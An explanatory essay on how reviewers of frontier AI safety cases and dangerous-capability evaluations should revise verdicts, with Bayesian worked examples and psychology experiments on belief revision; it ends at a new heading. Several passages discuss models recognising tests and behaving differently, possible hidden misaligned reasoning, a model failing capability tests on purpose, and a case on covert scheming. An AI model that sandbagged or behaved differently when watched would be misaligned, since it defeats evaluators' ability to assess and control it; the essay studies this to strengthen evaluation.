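# How reviewers of AI safety cases and dangerous-capability evaluations revise their conclusions on new evidence

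## What reviewers judge and what it means to revise a verdict

Developers of the most advanced AI models publish arguments that a given model is safe enough to use, backed by tests of what the model can do. Colleagues in the same company, outside evaluators, academics and government bodies then check the work. The checking seldom ends with the first judgement. New test results come in, the company changes the model or how people use it, and months of real use show whether incidents occur.

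A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software set how much assurance each level of danger requires. No such standard exists for frontier AI, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, so each developer has to decide for itself how much assurance is enough.

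Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports on its own models that are close to safety cases in form. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the weaker name for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because they wanted to set out how much risk they saw without claiming that it fell below a level fixed in advance. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, gave another reason: in other fields, the term "safety case" implies rigorous methods based on decades of statistics, and AI safety "is not there yet". Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

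### A model that fails its hacking tests

In an invented example, a company has trained a model called Heron and wants to sell it. The company's policy contains a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. (A real threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.) Heron would reach its threshold if it could take over a well-defended company network within a day, without an expert's help.

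To find out, the company runs a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Engineers build ten practice networks and give Heron a week on each. It gains a foothold in four and takes over none. The company issues a rule-out, a judgement that the model has not reached the threshold. Its safety case relies on that judgement to argue that Heron can't carry out a serious attack, so the risk of serious harm from releasing it is very low.

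Barrett and colleagues call this an inability argument. A developer whose model could do the damage would need a different argument, either that its controls would stop the model or that people can trust the model not to try. The cyber case they examine claims that the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods, even with every safeguard off, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Heron's ten failures are mostly evidence about conventional attacks, and a reviewer can learn very little from them about methods that nobody thought to test.

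They may also be weak evidence about conventional attacks, because Heron's failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability. The testers might not have tried hard enough. Elicitation is the effort made to bring out a model's full ability during a test, and it can include better prompts, extra training and access to tools. One company's framework lists these three methods, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it half marks for elicitation because the company had not linked them to the effort that a real attacker would make.

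METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, raised a similar doubt about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had reported that the model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought it plausible that Opus 4 could reliably do hour-long software tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a consensus vote over 1,000 samples. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and combine attempts. METR did not think this made the model dangerous, partly because such an expensive setup is impractical. Still, the existence of such setups means that a finding that a model cannot do a task depends heavily on who tested it and how much they could spend.

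The other doubt is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Heron, for example, might notice that a practice network has no real employees. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the reassuring results of the company's alignment tests might be partly due to the model recognising them as tests.

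For reasons like these, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Reviewers who rule out a capability are therefore making a judgement, even when no test has found it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have warned that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in some of their models.

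### Who does the reviewing

The developer's own risk team usually sees the most evidence. Anthropic's first sabotage report took about six months, and most of the later work was finding out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. Bowman said that this meant talking to hundreds of people. The team writes the assessment, but under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards.

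Anthropic also has an internal challenge team called Alignment Stress-Testing. It had the same information as the report's writers, and by Bowman's account it checked their facts, analyzed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. It disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Its critique goes to the executives, who can overrule the team.

An outside evaluator works by agreement with the developer, and that agreement determines how much of the evidence it sees. For the 2025 review, METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal critique and samples of test data. It asked Anthropic to confirm a written list of assumptions, and had interviewed one employee by the time it published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.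 Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced much broader, employee-like access for a METR team. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team has six members, with company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Whatever its access, an outside evaluator decides only which conclusions it will endorse. The terms on which it may publish are also part of the question of its independence.

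A reviewer who works from public documents has to guess at what they leave out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. They had little contact with the company. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. Such a team has no say in the company's decisions, but it can give outsiders reasons to believe or doubt the argument.

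Government institutes, often called AI safety or security institutes, also have an interest in safety cases. Their access and powers vary. An institute sees what developers agree to show it or are legally required to show it, and its power to hold up a release depends on its legal mandate.

### Five things that can change

In March, a reviewer called Ruth signs a judgement about Heron. She concludes that the risk of serious harm is very low (her verdict), and she is 95% sure of it (her confidence). She thinks so because Heron took over none of the ten networks (her grounds). Her judgement covers every product built on Heron until the end of the year (the scope), and the company's threshold is still a takeover within a day (the threshold). Any one of these five can change while the other four stay the same, so saying that a reviewer "changed her mind" doesn't specify what changed.

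**The verdict.** The verdict is the part outsiders notice, and the hardest to change without changing anything else. A reviewer can do so to correct a slip. Suppose Ruth's reasoning put the chance of serious harm at 1 in 2,000 a year, but she wrote "very low", which the company's scale reserves for anything under 1 in 10,000. She corrects the word to "low" and changes nothing else. Far more often, the verdict worsens because its grounds have changed, as when another team gives Heron better tools and it takes over six of the ten networks. In a real case, Anthropic's August 2026 report downgraded the safety verdict that the company had given itself in February, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers ought to be suspicious of a verdict that changes when there was no slip and its grounds are the same.

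**A reviewer's confidence can change while the verdict stays the same.** Ruth learns from the logs that Heron remarked, in three of the ten tests, that the network looked artificial. She still thinks the risk is very low, for the same reason as before, but now she is only 80% sure. Barrett and colleagues explain the distinction with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 95% of the time, a figure that describes the forecasting and not the weather. They also show that confidence falls quickly when an argument has many parts. To be 95% sure of a small fragment of a cyber safety case, with seven independent parts that all had to hold, they needed to be about 99.3% sure of each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). METR's 2025 review contains a real example of lowered confidence. The evaluators thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss.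 This made them slightly less confident, but they still agreed that the risk was low.

A reviewer can change the **grounds** for a verdict without changing the verdict. In May an engineer discovers that a configuration error had made all ten practice networks impossible for anyone to take over, so Heron's failures on them no longer count as evidence. By then an outside team has run Heron on ten correctly configured networks, and it has failed on those too. Ruth keeps her verdict and her 95%, but now bases them on the outside team's results. Something similar happened when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, some of which had appeared only after the model's release.

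**The scope.** In June the company gives Heron to its own engineers, with long-term memory and permission to run programs. Ruth has no new evidence about the version on the company's website, so she keeps her judgement of that version but rewrites it to cover nothing else. Scope is easy to leave vague. DeepMind said that its case applied to "internal deployment", and the outside reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. Scope also includes the date of the evidence. The evidence in Anthropic's first sabotage report stopped on 20 August 2025, but the company finalised the text on 26 October, as Anthropic (2025) states on its first page. Anyone who read the report on publication was therefore reading a judgement of the situation two months earlier.

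**The threshold.** In July the company tightens its policy to count a takeover within a week, rather than only within a day. Heron had a week on every network and never managed a takeover, so the rule-out stands on the same evidence and with the same confidence. If the company had instead counted any foothold, Heron would have crossed the threshold, with four footholds out of ten, even though the model hadn't changed. The risk of serious harm might still be very low, since a foothold is a long way from a takeover. Findings about a threshold and about risk can therefore differ, as they have in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

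### What a stable verdict can't tell you

Suppose a second reviewer, Tom, also judged Heron's risk very low in March, and that in August he and Ruth both say so again in identically worded published verdicts. Ruth has thrown out the broken tests, studied the replacements and narrowed what she vouches for, while Tom has filed the new material without reading it.

Keeping a verdict is often correct. Some evidence is about as likely to turn up whether Heron is dangerous or harmless, so by the rules of probability it should not change anyone's verdict. Other evidence points in opposite directions and cancels out. But people also cling to first judgements for bad reasons, which psychologists have studied at length, and from the outside the two cases look the same. Changing a verdict doesn't show that a reviewer is open-minded either, since they may have given way to the latest headline or to a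 complaint from the developer.

Waiting to see whether harm occurs reveals little about who was right. If Heron had a 1 in 100 chance of causing serious harm each year, "very low" would be badly wrong on the company's scale, but 99 times out of 100 the year would still pass without serious harm. Some dangers also have no agreed measurement to compare a verdict with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers still lack an established way to test whether AI systems would work against human control as they become more capable.

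A record of how Ruth's confidence, grounds and scope changed between March and August would distinguish her from Tom. It would be better still if she had stated in March what would change her verdict. METR asked Anthropic for something similar in 2025, when it wanted the company to identify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. Ruth could have written that the takeover of even two networks would end the rule-out. Anyone could then have checked her August verdict against the new results, and Tom, who had not read them, would have found it harder to repeat his.

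## How far new evidence should move a verdict

When Ruth read that Heron had called its practice networks artificial, her confidence in her verdict fell from 95% to 80%. Whether that drop was sensible depends on how often harmless and dangerous models make such remarks. If both make them equally often, she had no reason to change her confidence. If dangerous models make them far more often, 80% may still have been too high.

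The quantity she needs is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that relates evidence to belief, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

### One failed test

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Ruth's next assignment is to review the claim that a model called Kestrel lacks the ability to take over a company network. Based on similar models, she starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the claim is true, a probability of 80%. Kestrel then fails a test. A model without the ability would fail it 95% of the time (it would occasionally get in by luck), and a model with the ability would fail it 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5. Multiplying the starting odds by 9.5 gives 38 to 1, a 97.4% probability that Kestrel lacks the ability.

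A week later Ruth learns that elicitation was weak. The testers had given Kestrel poor tools, and even a capable model would have failed half the time with them. The ratio is now 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9, the odds are 7.6 to 1 and the probability is 88.4%. Nobody has shown that Kestrel can take over a network, but the test is weaker evidence than Ruth thought, so it should have raised her confidence by about 8 percentage points instead of 17.

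Ruth could easily go wrong here by starting from 97.4% and asking whether poor tools are a sign that Kestrel is dangerous. They aren't, so she would stay at 97.4%. But the news about the tools changes how much weight the old evidence deserves, rather than adding new evidence about Kestrel. She has to go back to odds of 4 to 1 and redo the calculation.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If Kestrel had failed a second test on a different network in the week before the bad news, Ruth could have multiplied her odds by 9.5 again to get 361 to 1, or 99.7%. That would be correct only if the tests were independent, so that a capable model that had failed the first would still have just a 10% chance of failing the second.

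But the same engineers ran both tests with the same prompts. If those prompts failed to bring out a capable model's ability the first time, they would probably fail again. If a capable model that failed the first test would fail the second 80% of the time, and a model without the ability would fail it 96% of the time, the second likelihood ratio is only 1.2. The probability that Kestrel lacks the ability then rises from 97.4% to 97.9%. By treating the tests as independent, Ruth would put the chance that Kestrel is capable at about 0.3% when it should be 2.1%. If poor tools would also make a capable model fail either both tests or neither, the news about elicitation lowers her probability that Kestrel lacks the ability from the mistaken 99.7% to about 88%.

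Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in safety-critical software, developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they advise looking for a second piece of evidence that would be surprising given the first alone, but not if the claim is also true. Another pass on a similar test is seldom surprising. For ordinary software, they suggest following tests with static analysis, which examines the program's code without running it. Kestrel's reviewers might ask skilled hackers to use the model as an assistant and see how far they get.

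A later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), shows how much dependence matters. In one example, two lines of support each give 49% confidence in a claim. Together they give 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they address exactly the same concerns, to 98%, if they address entirely different ones. In another example, an argument rests on three parts that merit 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. Total confidence is between 55% and 99.7%, depending on how the parts relate to one another.

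Barrett and colleagues required 99.3% confidence in each part of their cyber case, a figure they reached by multiplying the confidence in the parts together. Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed that rule but no longer recommend it for general use, because it gives very low overall confidence for any large argument, whatever its structure. They still accept it for chains in which every step has to succeed. In one of their examples, from the same cyber case, the developer must detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and then take the model offline. With 48%, 81% and 56% confidence in the three steps, multiplying gives about 22%, and they consider the method exact in this case.

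### Two kinds of doubt

A defeater is a doubt that, if it holds, shows that a claim is false or inadequately supported. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to believe that the claim is false, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are reasons to think that its support fails. Barrett and colleagues further divide undercutting defeaters by whether the problem is in the evidence itself or in the step from the evidence to the claim.

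Weak elicitation is an undercutting defeater for the claim about Kestrel, and it can normally do no more than cancel the test's effect on the verdict. If the tools were so bad that a capable model would have failed exactly as often as an incapable one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Ruth returns to 80%, where she began. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a similar case, in which engineers have validated the program that scores their tests, but on the previous version of the system. Where the requirements have since changed, that validation would look just as good whether or not the program now works, so it gives no evidence that the program works.

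The one exception is the case where a capable Kestrel would recognise the test and fail on purpose every time. Failure is then slightly more likely from a capable model than from an incapable one. The ratio drops to 0.95 and the probability to 79.2%, a little below where Ruth started, which makes the failure a very weak rebutting defeater.

If an outside team got Kestrel to take over a network, that would be a strong rebutting defeater. Suppose that, with the team's better tools, a capable model succeeds 90% of the time and an incapable one succeeds by fluke 5% of the time. A success would then divide Ruth's odds that Kestrel lacks the ability by 18, from 7.6 to 1 to about 0.42 to 1. The probability that it lacks the ability would fall from 88.4% to 30%.

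Assurance 2.0 uses logic as well as arithmetic to distinguish evidence that removes support for a claim from evidence that the claim is false. When a reviewer confirms a defeater, the method normally marks the affected claim as "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the safety case. A claim becomes "false" only if the defeater is its exact negation. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that going further would be a known fallacy, because even if good tests would establish that a model is safe, bad tests wouldn't necessarily establish that it is dangerous.

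After the news about elicitation, the claim about Kestrel is 88.4% likely to be true. It is also labeled "unsupported", which is a judgment about the safety case rather than about Kestrel. If the company requires 95% confidence for a rule-out, Ruth has to withdraw hers, even though she still thinks Kestrel probably lacks the ability.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a reviewer who investigates a doubt and finds nothing wrong should return to their earlier level of confidence or end up more confident than before. Baconian probability, a method named after Francis Bacon, counts how many of the listed doubts the reviewers have resolved, say eight out of ten. Confidence grows with the count, but *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method does not define by how much.

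Under Bayes' rule, how far a reviewer should move depends on whether she had already allowed for the doubt that the new evidence resolves. Suppose Ruth had thought there was a 1 in 4 chance that elicitation was weak. Averaged over weak and good elicitation, a capable model would then have had a 20% chance of failing the test, and the failed test would have raised her confidence that the model lacked the capability to only 95%. If she then investigates and finds that elicitation was good, her confidence should rise to 97.4%. If she had never considered the problem and was already at 97.4%, the same finding should leave her there.

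### When a case is finished

Under Assurance 2.0, a finished safety case must justify its conclusion so well that belief in it is "indefeasible". Rushby (2020) took this standard from epistemology in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, and chose it over certainty because being certain that a system is safe would require omniscience. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, the people responsible must have dealt with every doubt they have identified, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. Small doubts can remain if someone has examined them and consciously accepted them.

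After the first test of Kestrel, Ruth was 97.4% confident, above the 95% that her company's policy requires. But it was credible that the elicitation had been weak, and a quick calculation would have shown that this could lower her confidence to 88.4%. Her verdict could therefore always have been overturned, and she should have checked the tools before signing. Another doubt was that a capable model would have failed 15% of the time rather than 10%. That would have lowered her confidence only to 96.2%, so she could have noted it without investigating further.

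Under this method, reviewers also weigh each piece of evidence before they rely on it, using confirmation measures. One of these is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which dates from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. It is zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. For Kestrel's failed test, it falls from 0.98 to 0.28 (in base 10) after the poor tools are discovered. Bloomfield and Rushby want this figure alongside the final probability because the probability can be high even when the evidence added very little. Ruth's probability is 88.4%, for example, but it was already 80% before Kestrel had taken any test.

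Read strictly, the standard means that a verdict that meets it will seldom need revising. So when reviewers do have good reason to revise, someone had usually missed a credible doubt or left it unexamined. This will happen often for frontier AI. For example, the possibility that someone else could elicit more capability from a model is nearly always credible and could nearly always change the verdict.

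### Where the numbers come from

Ruth's 10% and 50% are guesses, and many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantifying confidence negatively and one positively. Graydon and Holloway altered the worked examples behind twelve published methods and found that all twelve could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that those methods also use probability to check an argument's logic, whereas their own method checks the logic first.

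Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that there are risks in expressing confidence either in words or in numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood "fair chance" differently from one another, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that were far too precise, while engineers had serious worries about the shuttle's seals in cold weather that they had not quantified.

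The best reply is to check how much the guesses matter. If poor tools would make a capable model fail anywhere from 30% to 70% of the time, the probability that Kestrel lacks the ability is between 84% and 93%. Ruth can't defend 88.4% to the decimal, but she had to come down from 97.4% anywhere in that range. Reviewers who disagree about Kestrel can also agree on whether each of them revised correctly. A reviewer who began at even odds would have reached 90.5% after the failed test, and one who began at 9 to 1 that Kestrel lacks the ability would have reached 98.8%. On learning of the poor tools, both must divide their odds by five, which takes them to 65.5% and 94.5%.

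This doesn't justify a starting point that had no basis, and the starting point strongly affects the conclusion. Aircraft makers have to show that catastrophic failures happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators certify aircraft anyway, because they have good reason to be confident in the design before the tests begin. That confidence depends on near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large AI model. Ruth's 4 to 1 therefore deserves more suspicion than an aircraft engineer's prior, and she should say where it came from. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* presents such numbers as useful mainly for less critical systems and for judging the doubts that remain.

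### Dangers that nobody listed

So far Ruth has considered only one ability, taking over a network. Kestrel might also do harm in a way that neither she nor the company has thought of, and hacking tests provide little evidence about that. If she puts the chance of such harm at 5%, she can't be more than 95% sure that Kestrel is safe, however many networks it fails to take over.

Bloomfield and Rushby add an explicit entry for "other doubts" to incomplete lists, so that the gap stays visible. Another option is to watch for new dangers after release, but Barrett and colleagues point out that it is hard to be confident of detecting a danger when you don't know what it looks like, and just as hard to estimate the risk of missing it. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand harm that nobody foresaw.

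I don't think any of these fully answers the objection, since no test supports the 5%. But Ruth can keep her verdict as narrow as her evidence. Despite the objection, she can still conclude that Kestrel probably can't take over a company network, though not that it is safe.

### Acting without a change of mind

A company may also have to act when nobody's belief has changed. Suppose stronger safeguards for Kestrel would cost $1 million and would prevent $20 million of expected damage if the model turned out to be capable. They are worth buying if the chance that it is capable exceeds 5%. After the first test Ruth put that chance at 2.6%, so the company didn't buy them. Then suppose that, before anyone finds out about the tools, the company starts selling Kestrel to hospitals, and the damage the safeguards would prevent rises to $50 million. The threshold falls to 2%, so the company should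 now buy the safeguards even though Ruth's estimate is still 2.6%.

Once she learns that the elicitation was weak, she raises her estimate to 11.6%, and at that level the safeguards are worth buying for either set of customers. She can recommend them while still believing that Kestrel probably lacks the ability.

Assurance 2.0 has a similar rule for the doubts that remain at the end. Reviewers may accept a doubt only if the likelihood that they have misjudged it, combined with its worst possible consequences, falls below a threshold. Small doubts can also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten doubts of one minor kind might be acceptable but a hundred would not. The method lets its users set the threshold, and Barrett and colleagues note that the required confidence should rise with the stakes.

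Reviewers should record what they believe about a model's risk separately from the rule for acting on that belief. Otherwise outsiders may take new safeguards as an admission that the model is dangerous, and a developer may argue that no new safeguards are needed because its reviewers haven't changed their minds.

### Moving too far

New evidence does not always justify a large revision. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive caution fills safety cases with unnecessary evidence and can cause good systems to be rejected.

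Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report contains an example of how a reviewer could overreact to new evidence. It concerns ordinary software and uses numbers they say they made up. A correct program passes its tests 98.53% of the time, and an incorrect one passes 33.07% of the time. Before the test, the odds that the program is correct are about 66 to 1. A failure divides those odds by only about 46, so the program is still 59.21% likely to be correct, though many people would conclude that it is faulty. This is partly because the method of judging the test results is itself unreliable. If the engineers first make sure that the specification is easy to test against, a failure leaves the program only 36.33% likely to be correct.

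The outside team's success with Kestrel calls for the same care. Ruth should now think that Kestrel probably has the ability, but her estimate still leaves a 30% chance that it doesn't. Reading the logs to see how Kestrel got in would probably settle the matter. Reacting to the weak elicitation as if it were a demonstrated takeover would be a worse error, because it would mistake an undercutting defeater for a rebutting one.

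A long record of revisions can show whether a reviewer tends to move too far or too little, which a single revision seldom does. Before the first test, Ruth could have calculated that her confidence would rise to 97.4% if Kestrel failed, which had a 78% chance of happening, and fall to 18.2% if it succeeded. Weighted by their chances, the two average 80%, which is where she started. In any test, a reviewer who weighs evidence correctly can often guess the direction of her next revision, since a small rise may be much more likely than a large fall, but the possible rises and falls must balance when weighted by their chances. So if Ruth's confidence falls a little in one review after another, with no large rises to make up for it, she is probably reacting too weakly to the first bad news. If it repeatedly plunges and then recovers, she is probably reacting too strongly.

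## Experiments on why people keep a first judgement

Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared how people revise their beliefs with the revisions Bayes' rule requires. People often revise too little, which can happen for several reasons.

Suppose Ruth is still 97.4% sure that Kestrel can't take over a company network when she gets all the bad news in one report: the outside team's takeover succeeded, and the company's own test used poor tools. Her confidence should fall to 30%, as before, but she says 68%.

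Ruth may be showing conservatism, which means updating in the right direction but too little. Conservative reviewers do this whichever way the evidence points, so she would also have moved too little if the news had been good.

Anchoring means staying too close to a starting estimate. It can look the same as conservatism, but in anchoring the starting number itself causes the error. A colleague who read about both tests in one afternoon, without writing down 97.4%, would arrive at 30%. Even an irrelevant number can act as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65.

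Ruth's 68% is what belief perseverance would produce, which means keeping a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. She divided her odds of 38 to 1 by 18 because of the takeover, which gives about 2.1 to 1, or 68%. But she still gave the company's failed test full credit after learning how poor it was.

Confirmation bias is seeking, interpreting or checking evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. For example, Ruth might search the outside team's logs for a reason to call the takeover a fluke, even though she would have accepted another failure without opening the logs.

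Motivated reasoning biases people toward what they want to be true, which may differ from what they believe. If Ruth had told a newspaper that Kestrel was dangerous and hoped to be proved right, she might accept the takeover at once and end up below 30%. Her pay could also give her a reason to prefer one answer. In *The Totalitarian Ego*, Greenwald (1980) reviewed evidence that people take responsibility for outcomes they wanted but not for those they didn't, and that they resist changing their minds. Either tendency could lead a reviewer to defend a signed verdict, so we can't tell from her defence alone which one caused it.

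### Chips from a bag

Ward Edwards, who made conservatism a research topic, used a task with a known right answer. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and a second holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant then estimates how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag.

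Most people say between 70% and 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the four extra red chips give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. An answer of 75% corresponds to odds of only 3 to 1.

In his 1968 review of such experiments, *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards wrote that people changed their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' theorem requires, but by too little. He estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as a single observation should have.

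Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments on what affects how far people's revisions fall short of Bayes' rule. The shortfall was smaller when each observation was weak evidence, but the starting probabilities and the amount of data made no difference. If the same holds for safety reviewers, they will weigh another slightly informative test fairly well but underrate strong evidence such as a demonstrated takeover. People also came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave their answers as odds on a logarithmic scale.

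Researchers disagreed about the cause. People might misjudge how much a single chip reveals, or they might judge each chip correctly but combine them badly. Edwards and his colleagues tested a system in which people estimated only the strength of each piece of evidence and a computer combined the estimates. It did far better than people who did both, which suggests that much of the error came from combining the evidence. Other researchers suspected that the error came from the task itself. Outside a laboratory, sources are seldom as reliable or as independent as draws from a bag, and people who have learned to discount them may also discount the chips.

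People can also overreact to new evidence. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave people short personality sketches and asked whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. One group had learned that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other group that the pool had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the first group. The two groups gave practically the same answers, because they judged by how much the person sounded like an engineer and ignored the pool. A reviewer who reads a log in which a model sounds like a skilled hacker could overreact in the same way.

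### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Experiments with chips don't test perseverance (keeping a judgement after its basis has been discredited), because nobody tells the participants afterwards that the draw was fake. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) tested it in two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and the experimenters told them that they had done well or badly, choosing at random who would hear which. The experimenters then explained this thoroughly, and the participants understood and accepted the explanation. Even so, those who had been told they did well went on rating their ability more highly than those who had been told they did badly.

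In the second experiment, observers watched the whole session, including the explanation. Ross and colleagues found that the observers also kept their first impressions of the participant's ability. Wounded or flattered pride therefore can't fully account for the effect, since the observers had no performance of their own to defend.

One likely reason is that people explain a result to themselves and still believe the explanation after the result is discredited. A woman who thinks she is good at spotting real notes may remember how well she understands her friends, and she still remembers this after the debriefing. Similarly, Ruth may have decided after Kestrel failed the test that models of its size can't plan a long attack. When she learns that the tools were poor, she may disregard the test but still believe this about the models, even though the test was her only reason for believing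 it.

Ross and colleagues also tried a debriefing that explained perseverance and how it works. This generally removed participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves. The result suggests that warning reviewers about perseverance might help, although a student's opinion of her own ability is very different from a judgement about an AI model.

### Mixed evidence and the order it comes in

Reviewers usually receive mixed evidence, and Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) studied how people respond to it. They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The experimenters swapped the two studies' methods for half the students, so neither conclusion had the better method overall.

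Both camps thought the study supporting their own view was more convincing and better conducted. After reading the same two studies, they also reported that their views had moved further apart. But Lord and colleagues had asked students to say how much their attitudes had changed. When Miller and colleagues (1993) instead measured attitudes before and after the reading, they found little sign of the camps moving apart. Biased reading of evidence is therefore better established than the idea that mixed evidence makes people's views more extreme.

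The order of evidence also affects the final judgement. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) proposed that people who revise after each item adjust their current belief in proportion to how far it can still move in that direction, so opposing evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. In a simple illustration, a belief starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, supporting evidence moves it halfway to 1, and opposing evidence moves it halfway to 0. Supporting evidence followed by opposing evidence takes the belief to 0.75 and then to 0.375, while the reverse order takes it to 0.25 and then to 0.625. Under Bayes' rule, the order of two independent pieces of evidence would make no difference.

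In Hogarth and Einhorn's experiments with mixed evidence, people who gave a judgement after every item tended to give the last one too much weight. A team that reissues its verdict after every new test may therefore be at more risk of giving too much weight to the latest result than to the first. Hogarth and Einhorn expected first impressions to have more influence in other conditions, for example when people read a long series of items and their attention flags.

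### When distrust is reasonable

The students in the death penalty experiment rated a study as weaker when they disagreed with its conclusion. This is not necessarily a bias, because an implausible result can be a good reason to doubt its source. If a stranger reports that a coin came up heads 40 times in a row, most people will rightly doubt the stranger before they doubt that the coin is fair.

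The same reasoning applies to a surprising test result. Suppose Ruth is 95% sure that a model lacks some ability, and Tom is only 50% sure. A group neither of them knows announces that it got the model to show the ability. Both think there is a 90% chance that the group is careful. A careful group would announce this 90% of the time if the model had the ability and 1% of the time if it did not. A careless group would announce it half the time either way.

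Tom's confidence that the model lacks the ability should fall from 50% to 6%, and he should still be 89% sure that the group is careful. Ruth's confidence that the model lacks the ability should fall from 95% to 57%, but she should be only about 50% sure that the group is careful, because carelessness was a more plausible explanation of the result for her than for Tom. Neither has made a mistake, but to an observer they would look like the two camps of students, each rating the evidence by whether they liked its conclusion. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed that, with more complicated background beliefs, two people who follow Bayes' rule can even change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence.

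Even if Ruth distrusts the group, she still has to lower her estimate by 38 points. If she stays at 95% because she assumes the group must have been careless, she is using her verdict to dismiss the evidence against it. It would also be suspicious if she noticed faults in the group's method that she would have overlooked if the group had agreed with her.

### Do peer reviewers stick to their first scores?

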